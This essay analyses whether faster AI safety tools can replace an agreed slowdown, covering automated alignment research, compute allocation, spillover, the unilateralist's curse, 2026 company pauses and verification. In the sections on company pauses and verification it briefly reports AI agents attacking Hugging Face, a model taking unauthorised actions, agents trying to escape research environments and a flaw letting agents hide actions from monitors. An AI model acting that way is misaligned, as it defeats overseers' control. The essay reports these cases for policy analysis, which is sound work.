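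The gap may be smaller, partly because much of capabilities research also depends on judgement, such as choosing which expensive experiments to run. Companies also have a strong commercial interest in teaching AI systems to do work that is hard to score, such as product design or drug discovery, and Carlsmith expects some of the methods they develop for this to help with alignment. Chan and colleagues also suggest that forecasting, a protective use of AI, might be easier to automate than the dangerous capabilities it guards against. They propose that companies measure the gap, for example by surveying safety and capabilities staff separately about how much AI speeds up their work.

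### Who decides what the agents work on

An outside project can run its own research agents, but a company decides what to do with the agents and chips it owns. Suppose a company employs 900 people on capabilities and 100 on safety. It then gets AI agents that can do the work of 10,000 researchers, and assigns 1 percent of them to safety and the rest to capabilities. The safety effort doubles, from the equivalent of 100 people to 200, while the capabilities effort grows twelvefold, from 900 to 10,800. The company could truthfully announce that it had doubled its work on safety, even though safety's share of its research had fallen from 10 percent to under 2 percent.

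Carlsmith lists this kind of underinvestment among his main practical worries. In an October 2025 interview with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours noted that AI companies planned to redirect resources to safety at the critical time, but that none had committed a particular share of their AI labour. A company can set such a share without anyone else's consent, which makes this one of the clearest examples of what a single project can do alone. But competition discourages it, because chips used for safety research can't be used to build the next product.

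Companies also control the models that matter most for testing. In one of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version used only about 2,400 training examples and reached 65 percent on a Petri test covering the ten failures, against 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet had been optimising for that same test, and the result gives no evidence about failures outside the ten. Still, the experiment is closer than those on small models to the situation Carlsmith has in mind, in which one AI system helps align a more capable one. An outsider couldn't have run the experiment without access to Anthropic's unfinished model.

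Suppliers also affect this kind of research by restricting what their rented models will do. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research.

Outsiders could at least find out how companies divide their resources. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how they allocate compute, and that governments set up ways for them to report it confidentially. Published figures would give staff, customers and regulators something specific to object to, though they wouldn't change a company's priorities by themselves.

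### What outside money buys

The largest outside effort considered here is the Alignment Project, a fund led by the British government. The UK AI Security Institute says the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, with up to £1 million for each. That is an average of roughly £450,000 per project. Recipients can also get access to compute and advice from the institute's scientists, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

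Sampura Research, a non-profit founded by former Google researchers, has raised $6.5 million and has pledges for another $4.2 million, according to NDTV Profit. It plans to build a "judge" that checks AI systems for unsafe behaviour and refers cases to a person when its AI component is uncertain. The judge could serve as a grader that agents can't easily fool, which is one of the hardest parts of an automated research system to build. The Thinking Machines grants mentioned earlier are much smaller, at up to $50,000 each in computing credits.

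NDTV Profit contrasts Sampura's $6.5 million budget with the billions of dollars Google spends on AI. Even if Google spent only $2 billion, Sampura's budget would be about 0.3 percent of that. No outside group of this size can train its own frontier model or repeat a company's largest experiments.

Google's total includes the cost of products and data centres, and most of it has nothing to do with safety research, so the comparison doesn't show how much outsiders spend on safety relative to the companies. The companies also fund some of the outside work. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's money, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and Anthropic is also a backer.

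A large company can also spend very little on a particular question. Rishub Jain, a co-founder of the non-profit Sampura, worked on combining human and AI oversight at Google DeepMind. In 2024 his team found that the combination did only modestly better than AI alone, and his colleagues didn't want to pursue it as far as he did. Jain says he will have more resources for this work at Sampura. A few million dollars can therefore make a large difference to a neglected question, though his colleagues may have been right not to pursue this one further.

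How far outside money goes also depends on the experiment. At an assumed price of $10 per chip-hour, a $50,000 grant would buy 5,000 chip-hours, enough for more than 60 searches like those by Chen and colleagues, not counting the agents' fees or the scoring. But Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time. If each of 150 experiments took 48 hours on eight chips, a single search would need 57,600 chip-hours and cost $576,000 at the same price. The average Alignment Project grant could not cover that after paying the team's staff.

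Outsiders can still influence what companies' agents do without paying for the compute. Chen's agents worked towards public benchmarks that other researchers had written, such as MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it seemed too minor in weaker models. A small team that found a reliable way to measure such a failure would make research on it easier for everyone to automate. In the earlier example, raising the share of safety research that agents can do from 50 to 65 percent would increase its speed from 1.8 to 2.4 times the original.

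Companies would still have to choose to use the benchmark, but a ready-made test reduces the work involved. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also comes with published code for an agent that repairs safety failures with little human help, and Chen and colleagues have published their code too. The team could therefore start by using an open model to check that agents can make progress on its test. The team should keep some of the questions private, because otherwise an agent can train a model to recognise the test's format without changing how the model behaves elsewhere.

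## When speeding up a safety tool does harm

An agent that searches for ways to make a model less sycophantic could search for ways to make it a better programmer if given different benchmarks. Automated safety research is therefore a hard case for premise 5, that a tool's side effects don't outweigh its benefits. A safety tool can speed up AI in general or help people with bad intentions. Because a single project needs nobody's permission, there may be nobody to stop it if its builders have misjudged the tool.

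### Weighing a tool against lost time

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't claim that spillover is harmless. In their appendices, published by Forethought, they compare the expected benefit of having a tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if the project didn't go ahead and advanced AI arrived later as a result. Let $A$ again be the number of months by which the project brings the tool forward, and $v$ the benefit of each of those months. Let $S$ be the number of months by which it brings advanced AI forward, and $w$ the value of each month of preparation lost. The project is worth doing if

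$$vA > wS.$$

A negotiation tool could attract more investment to AI by adding to the hype, but it could also slow AI progress by drawing talented people away from other AI work. The net effect would probably be very small, though it could be larger for automated research.

The numbers in this table are purely illustrative. Benefits and harms are in percentage points of catastrophic risk, and the benefit of each month of earlier access is assumed to be 0.02 points for the negotiation tool and 0.1 points for automated safety research.

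| | Negotiation tool | Automated safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Tool arrives earlier by | 6 months | 6 months |
| Benefit | 0.12 points | 0.60 points |
| Advanced AI arrives earlier by | 1 day | 3 months |
| Net effect if a month of preparation is worth 0.1 points | +0.12 | +0.30 |
| Net effect if a month of preparation is worth 0.3 points | +0.11 | −0.30 |

Someone would reject the negotiation tool only if they valued a month of preparation at more than 3.6 points, but the threshold for rejecting the research tool is just 0.2 points. People who disagree about how dangerous fast AI progress is can therefore agree on building the negotiation tool but disagree about the research tool. The rule doesn't settle that dispute, because nobody has measured $S$ or $w$ for automated research.

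*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives one reason to think that $w$ is large. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level of capability before better ones replace them. If a research tool doubles the safety work done each month but its spillover halves the time spent at each level, researchers get no more done per level than before. The paper adds that fierce competition draws people and AI labour away from safety.

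A company could make up for some of the lost time by giving safety research more compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same research shares and assumes that a developer at full speed takes 18 months to get through the takeoff period, which ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the developer's stock of chips stayed constant, safety research would get the equivalent of 0.9 months of the developer's entire compute over that period. Cutting the period to 15 months would reduce this to 0.75 months, and raising safety's share from 5 to 6 percent would restore it.

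This makes the loss look smaller than it probably is. Chips can't replace the months that a parliament needs to pass a law or that people need to judge what the research means. An outside project that shortens the period also can't make the developer devote a larger share to safety. But in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, some of the danger comes from having a capable model in use and builds up every month, so extra time at a dangerous level also adds risk. Both papers derive their results from assumptions, and neither measures the value of a month.

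### Measuring spillover

A project can't observe how much it has sped up AI in general, but it can test whether its methods make models more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that safety researchers do this routinely. Suppose a model scores 60 on both a safety test and a test of general ability. One method raises only the safety score, to 70, while another raises both scores to 70. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the second method's gain in general ability a *capabilities externality*. They consider its overall effect on safety unclear, because a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. They wanted researchers to improve the *safety-capabilities balance*, which means raising safety by more than general progress alone would have.

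Some researchers reply that they need more capable models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that plenty of other people were already advancing capabilities, and that safety researchers could use the results when they came. This is a good answer for someone who studies models, but it works less well for someone building an automated safety researcher, because such a tool is useful only if it is good at research.

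In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often safety tests measured something separate from general ability. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score per model and calculated how closely safety scores tracked it. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability or training compute. The correlation with the capability score was 82 percent for a test of moral knowledge and 81 percent for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Resistance to jailbreaks had a weak negative correlation, and sycophancy got worse as models became more capable. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

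A high correlation in this result means that more capable models score better on the safety test. It doesn't show that work on the test makes models more capable, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that safety work speeds up AI. The result bears more directly on premise 2, because if general progress will improve a property anyway, a project that works on that property may hardly change when the improvement arrives.

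A forecasting project can also report a better Brier score by switching to a newer model, even if its own work has achieved nothing. Across the models in the paper, the Brier score on a general-knowledge test was almost a measure of accuracy, with a correlation of 95.5 percent, while a measure of *calibration* (how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies) had a correlation of only 20 percent. Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and is right 60 percent of the time, while another is always 90 percent confident and is right 80 percent of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. The second is overconfident but gets a better (lower) score of 0.17 because it is right more often. Testing each model with and without the project's scaffolding would help separate the project's contribution from the model's.

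Several studies of newer models in 2025 and 2026 suggest that the word "safety" is even less informative. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions meant to reveal social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had already found that one part of BBQ correlated with capability, yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

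Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that how closely a safety test tracks general capability can depend on how the test is scored. R-Judge tests whether a model can identify unsafe actions in records of AI agents' behaviour. Models' headline scores correlated at 0.76 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records they correctly identified correlated at only 0.16. A program that called every record unsafe would have a headline score of 0.69, better than five of the 21 models, although it would be useless as a monitor.

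More capable models aren't reliably safer either. In fictional scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets, Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge behaved somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The sample was only 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and another correlation in the same study went from −0.64 with seven models to almost zero with 18. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safe behaviour.

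These studies compare finished models, so they can't show how much spillover a project's own work causes. Hendrycks and Mazeika's original test is still the best starting point for measuring that. A project that fine-tunes a model on outbreak reports could test it on mathematics and programming before and after. If the outbreak score rises by ten points and the others stay the same, there is little cause for concern. If the programming score also rises by four points, the project should look for narrower training data. Chen and colleagues' system checked only for losses in general ability, so it rejected methods that clearly reduced it but not those that increased it.

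Even a complete check would miss some spillover. The code that manages a team of research agents may be exactly what a capabilities team needs, even if the fine-tuned model is no better at programming. A project can keep such code private, but then other safety researchers can't use it.

### Secret deals and expensive foresight

The negotiation tool causes almost no spillover, but it may be one of the easier tools to misuse. A confidential mediator that finds a deal between two health ministries could also find one between two companies that want to fix prices. Forethought's sketches of coordination tools list possible uses that include price-setting, crime rings, coup plots, and AI companies colluding against the rest of society. Small groups with a clear common interest already organise more easily than the public, and a tool that helps everyone coordinate may help them first.

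The need to trust each other often holds plotters back. Suppose an officer needs five colleagues for a coup, and each one he approaches has a 20 percent chance of reporting him. The chance that none does is $0.8^5$, or about 33 percent. One of Forethought's proposed tools would learn privately what people want and introduce those who could work together. If such a tool revealed the officers' names only once all of them had agreed, the ringleader would no longer have to risk asking. But if the tool's data were open enough to expose him, a government or company could use the same data to spy on everyone else. Forethought suggests a filter that controls who sees what, but isn't sure how best to resolve the conflict between exposing plotters and protecting privacy.

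Forethought uses *defence-favoured* design to mean choosing which versions of a technology to speed up, instead of speeding up all of them. It considers a tool fairly safe if it is transparent, like a facilitator whose discussions everyone in a group can read. It also favours giving some tools to as many people as possible, such as software that reads an organisation's rules and predicts how people could exploit them. A faction that had this software to itself could use it to take over a company or weaken a democracy, but if everyone had it, other members could close the loopholes first.

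Transparency is harder to combine with the most valuable uses. The AI treaty inspector described earlier has to forget a state's secrets after reporting whether it has complied. Having such systems keep a sealed record that a court could open could make conspiracies riskier, but a foreign intelligence service might steal the record, so the state would have good reason to refuse the inspection. A project could include sealed records in a version for business deals and leave them out of a version for treaties, provided it could stop businesses from using the treaty version.

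Forethought gives two main reasons to go ahead anyway. People may need better coordination to get through the development of advanced AI safely, and these tools are so useful that somebody will almost certainly build them, perhaps with less care. The second reason supports designing the tools well more than building them quickly. If a careless company would release a tool for secret negotiation in two years, a project that releases an equally secret one next year only gives conspirators an extra year. If the project's version has safeguards and becomes the standard, few people may ever use the careless version. Forethought says it doesn't yet know which designs are best and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else.

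Forecasting and planning tools raise a different concern because they could help someone plan a fraud as well as help a ministry prevent an epidemic. Forethought calls them "double-edged swords" in its February 2026 sketches of these tools. If more computing power keeps improving foresight, whoever can pay most could outmanoeuvre or manipulate everyone else. For example, if every tenfold increase in spending made forecasts two percentage points more accurate, a company that spent a thousand times as much as a ministry would have a six-point advantage. If the gains stopped after the first tenfold increase, the advantage would be only two points.

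So far, money doesn't seem to have given forecasters much of an advantage in public contests. The winner of the Metaculus Cup, for example, had a low budget. But everyone in those contests uses largely the same public information. A large company or an intelligence service can add private data, and Forethought admits that actors with privileged access would have a big advantage in analysing political events. Forethought still guesses that such tools would do more good than harm, because there is so much room to make better use of public information, but it says it isn't confident.

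Forethought thinks these tools are most likely to be beneficial if many people have them. A single project can help widen access by setting a low price or publishing its code. It can't stop a rich user from running the published code on far more chips, but it can make sure that a small ministry has a good version too. In cyber defence, wide access also helps attackers, who can use the same tools to find flaws. This is probably less of a problem for foresight tools, because an official who knows that a fraud is likely can act against it even if the fraudster has the same forecast.

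### When ten people could build the same bad idea

A project can weigh all of this honestly and still mistake a harmful technology for a good one. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt say that someone who wants to speed up a good technology "can just go and do it", and a project that has made this mistake can do the same.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe what happens when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone. Suppose a project is in fact harmful, but each of $N$ people has a probability $p$ of mistakenly thinking it good. If their errors are independent and everyone acts on their own judgement, the chance that at least one of them starts it is

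$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If ten people each have a 10 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is about 65 percent. With 20 people it is 88 percent. This can cause harm even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. The paper's clearest example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a few European rabbits to Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits, but one person's misjudgement was enough to cause a lasting plague.

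The errors of AI safety organisations probably aren't independent, since their staff read the same papers and often know each other. If all ten relied on one analysis, the chance of a mistake would fall back to 10 percent, but if that analysis were wrong, nobody in the group would object.

When a tool is good, having more potential builders helps, because at least one is likely to see its value even if others are too cautious. The curse therefore matters most for tools that could either help or do harm, such as automated research and confidential coordination. In the illustrative table, people who value a month of preparation at 0.1 points would build the research tool and those who value it at 0.3 would not, so the tool gets built whichever group is right. The curse also does less damage when people can undo the action. A project can shut down a tool that runs on its own servers but can't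 recall code it has published, so it may be sensible to run a doubtful tool as a service for a few months before publishing its code.

### What the remedies cost

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position hold back enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. Each of the three ways they suggest doing this takes away some of the speed or freedom that makes acting alone attractive.

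People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. One organisation might learn that another has already tested a research agent and found that it mostly helped capabilities. But a project may not know who else is considering the same idea, and describing a dangerous idea can spread it. People also often disagree after hearing the same arguments.

A potential builder who can't talk to the others can still be more cautious by asking, "If I turn out to be the only one who thinks this is a good idea, is it still likely to be one?" In the paper's model, a project's true value is a random number centred on zero, and each person's estimate contains a random error with the same spread. If only one person could act, they should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, for one above 1.

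| Four people could act | Each acts on an estimate above 0 | Each acts on an estimate above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone starts a bad project (true value −1) | 50% | 9% |
| Someone starts a good project (true value +1) | Over 99% | 94% |

The higher threshold prevents most of the group's bad projects and few of its good ones, so it is well worth adopting. It is much less worthwhile for a project that wrongly believes others would build the same tool. If nobody else would build it, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that a good project goes ahead from 84 to 50 percent. This may be the case for neglected tools, which are the kind Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend.

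People can also keep their own opinion but let a group decide what to do. A majority vote would almost eliminate the problem in the example with ten people, because the chance that at least six of them independently make the same mistake is only about 1 in 7,000. Requiring everyone's consent would block too many good projects. If each of ten people had a 90 percent chance of recognising a good project, all ten would approve it only 35 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic person decides for everyone.

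Voting takes time, and somebody has to choose the voters. A vote among only the people who could build the tool leaves out those who considered the idea harmful and never learned how to build it, as well as everyone else the tool would affect. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks together at a conference in February 1975. The pause lasted roughly eight months, as long as the entire speed-up in the invented example of the virus-forecasting tool. A project could instead imagine how a vote would go, which takes an afternoon, but people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

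One objection is that much of human progress came from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote that included the public might have supported Ellsberg. They also concede that when people are too deferential for other reasons, the curse can bring a group closer to the right amount of independent action. It may have a similar effect on safety tools that benefit everyone, because free riding already discourages people from building them.

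Before starting, a project should therefore find out why nobody has built its tool. If the reason is that regulators are few and pay little, the lack of competitors isn't evidence about whether the tool is dangerous. If three capable teams decided against building it because they thought it would do more harm than good, that is evidence against building it, and the project should talk to them first. A few weeks of such conversations would use up only a small part of an eight-month lead. They could use up most of the gain if a company would have released the tool a month later anyway, but then the world would also lose little if the project never went ahead.

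## Whether faster safety tools can replace an agreed slowdown

In 2026 many people inside the AI companies began asking for slower development of the most capable models everywhere, which is a much broader delay than one project holding back its own tool for a few weeks to consult others. Safety tools might make this slowdown unnecessary if they are built fast enough. They might also make it easier to agree on, or give companies an excuse to avoid it.

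### How much slowing down people want

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt mostly argue for speeding up helpful AI applications. In March 2025 they suggested that perhaps 30 percent of the people working on existential risk should focus on this, and that more than half might do so later. But they did not present these tools as a replacement for restraint. Some of their examples are tools for slowing down, such as negotiation software that helps companies and countries find alternatives to racing. They also think better information security would make it easier to agree not to race.

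Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue for much more. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, and eventually to use it. The halt would last until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which might take decades. Like Buterin's proposal to cut the world's computing power, the switch would be worth having even if people don't want to use it yet. Barnett and Scher admit it would be difficult to build and would delay AI's benefits. They are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology instead, because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against.

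The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" falls between these positions. In it, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They wrote that competition was too intense for any company to slow down alone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter and set out his own plan in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first of these. The limits would need other companies' agreement and, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo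 que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes, an exemption from US competition law so that rivals could discuss them.

The Institute for Progress would make a slowdown depend on evidence. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) proposes defining in advance when automated AI research becomes likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, policy would encourage it to move resources from its riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. In the earlier example, a company with 900 people on capabilities and 100 on safety could move 300 people to safety, which would cut its capabilities staff by a third and quadruple its safety staff. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they mainly recommend preparations that would be useful either way.

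### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in 2026 without waiting for an agreement. Most of the pauses were in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Anthropic's latest delay is in *pretraining*, the long and expensive first stage that gives a model its basic abilities.

| Company and period | What it paused or delayed | Length | What prompted it |
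|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model had dangerous cyber abilities |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, including unauthorised actions by a model during a government security test |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited access to the internet |
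| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

All four were partial or short. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold in August but continued smaller-scale training, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic also continued smaller-scale research during its November delay, which Amodei acknowledges will make up for some of the lost time. The next model may therefore arrive less than six weeks late. Amodei has also said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

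Anthropic's delay didn't stop competitors from releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Those releases depended partly on earlier training, so they don't show how much Google trained during the delay. Anthropic itself released new versions of two of its models on 9 November, though it later paused the general release of new frontier models.

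These pauses support a narrower version of the claim that delay needs consensus. A company can stop its own work, but it can't make others stop. Its own commitment to pause may not last, either. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic still chose to pause that summer.

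Outsiders also have trouble checking a voluntary pause. The critical newsletter Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that only Anthropic knew when pretraining was originally due to start and only Anthropic will see it begin. The company did disclose the delay to investors in October as a business risk, which is some evidence that it is real, because a false disclosure could bring legal trouble. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that he wanted predictable and verifiable pacing across the industry instead of one-off decisions.

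One company's example can sometimes achieve part of what an agreement would. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's September essay by promising to admit independent evaluators too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies copy responsible practices to attract staff and customers. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model, so the practice may spread more easily than pauses do.

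### How much time a pause can buy

As in the earlier example of three developers, a leader's pause delays the frontier only until the runner-up catches up. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company three months ahead could therefore delay the frontier by six weeks, but not by six months.

A group of companies faces the same limit. If every American company slowed down and Chinese developers kept their old pace, the Americans could gain at most 6 to 12 months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so an agreement within the United States would provide one year at best, unless the American lead grew. This is partly why he also wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s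 3 steps to pace AI development*.

A pause of a given length also matters more as progress speeds up. The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic from the inside and reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the increase probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. At twice the old speed, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a 12-week delay would have before.

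Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes a law that would limit this feedback directly. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. If the wait is $w$ days, then however fast the models work, AI systems that each build their own successor can go through at most

$$\frac{365}{w}$$

generations a year. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted on its own, allows about 26. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the law would allow about six or four. The limit has little effect while people still need many months to develop a model, but it becomes much stricter if AI systems can do the work in days. Older models can keep working on the successor in the meantime, so the limit slows the loop without stopping research.

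This rule speeds up safety work as well as slowing down capabilities work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safety and security researchers can use a new model during the wait, once the company has confirmed it is safe to use internally. This gives them a head start, much as the defenders had with Mythos Preview. If a new model arrived every 120 days, a 14-day wait would leave capabilities researchers 106 days with the newest model, and a 90-day wait would leave them 30. In both cases, safety researchers could use it for nearly all 120 days.

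The advantage depends on telling the two kinds of research apart, which is difficult when the same agents can do both. Anthropic currently decides for itself which research counts as which kind.

### Whether verification would bring an agreement

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, give one reason to expect better verification to help. They say the September pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position, and that OpenAI increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

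Whether more information would be enough depends on what each company wants. Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But a company might prefer to slow down as long as its rival does too. Suppose one company scores the possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
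| Company races, and mainly wants safety | 3 | 2 |
| Company races, and mainly wants to win | 5 | 2 |

Let $q$ be the probability that the rival slows down. The company that mainly wants safety should slow down if

$$4q > 3q + 2(1-q),$$

which means that $q$ must be above two-thirds. An inspection that raises its confidence from 50 to 80 percent changes its decision. The company that mainly wants to win should race even if it is certain that its rival has slowed down, so proof alone doesn't help.

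Verification can still restrain that second company if its rival would respond to cheating. Suppose they agree to slow down for 12 months, and each would start racing as soon as it caught the other cheating. Complying earns 4 points a month, or 48 in total. Cheating earns 5 a month until the rival notices after $d$ months, and 2 a month after that, or $24 + 3d$ in total. Cheating therefore earns more only if it stays hidden for more than eight months. A tool that detects large training runs within weeks could make the agreement hold, unless a few weeks of cheating would give the company a lead that nobody could overcome.

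The evidence that outsiders can check what happens inside an AI company is encouraging but limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this. At Anthropic, METR could report its main findings, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that neither company has given evaluators all of the promised "employee-like access", partly because both have trade secrets to protect. An inspection tool that could check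 a claim without exposing those secrets would remove one obstacle, even before anyone used it for a treaty.

A shared measure of capability would also help, because companies can't agree on a threshold without one. OpenAI proposes *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Its chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and misses improvements in reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. An independent group could work on a better measure without anyone's permission, though using it would require access to the strongest models.

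But an agreed slowdown also requires governments that want one. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to exclude China. A government with those views resembles the company that mainly wants to win. The two countries have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is progress but doesn't limit anyone's training. Verification tools could make an agreement easier to reach, but there is no sign yet that they would make these governments want one.

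### Speed multiplied by time

A slowdown can also help people finish protective work. During its 11-day pause in September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web relies on. Brotli's developers had corrected the code in February, before anyone knew the bug was a security problem, but didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them about it. Anthropic says it has used its latest delay to move staff to security and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Both companies could have done this work without a pause, but pausing made it easier to free up staff and chips.

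The software flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers show how better tools and extra time combine. If maintainers kept up their pace of May to November, or if better tools doubled it, they would patch roughly this many:

| Time before attackers catch up | Current pace | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Two years | 2,400 | 4,700 |

If no new reports arrived, doubling the pace and adding a year would together clear November's backlog of 4,458 flaws, but neither would be enough alone. If the true backlog were only 2,000, either would be enough. So faster tools can replace a slowdown when fairly little work remains, but a larger backlog may need both.

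Much of the disagreement about AI safety is about how much work it will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a large difference. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope automation could turn alignment from a problem nobody can solve in time into one that mostly needs enough compute. If Barnett and Scher are right that the work could take decades, doubling the speed of research would shorten a 20-year halt to 10 years, which would be extremely valuable but wouldn't make the halt unnecessary.

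Nobody knows how much alignment work is left, and there is no agreed count of the unsolved problems. This uncertainty is a good reason to pursue both faster safety tools and an agreed slowdown, since relying on tools alone leaves little room for error if there is more work than expected.

Tools also affect how useful extra time is. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers now worry about. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A slowdown in turn makes some tools more valuable. A forecasting system's scaffolding stays useful for longer if no new general model replaces it, and its builders have more time to win over a ministry.

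A strict halt would also hurt builders of safety tools, because their tools would stop gaining from better models. The loss might be small at first, because existing models can already do many useful jobs that nobody has built an application for. It would grow as builders used up those opportunities. Exempting safety work would avoid some of this loss, but it would also make it easier for companies to continue risky research by calling it safety work.

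### Tools as a reason to keep going

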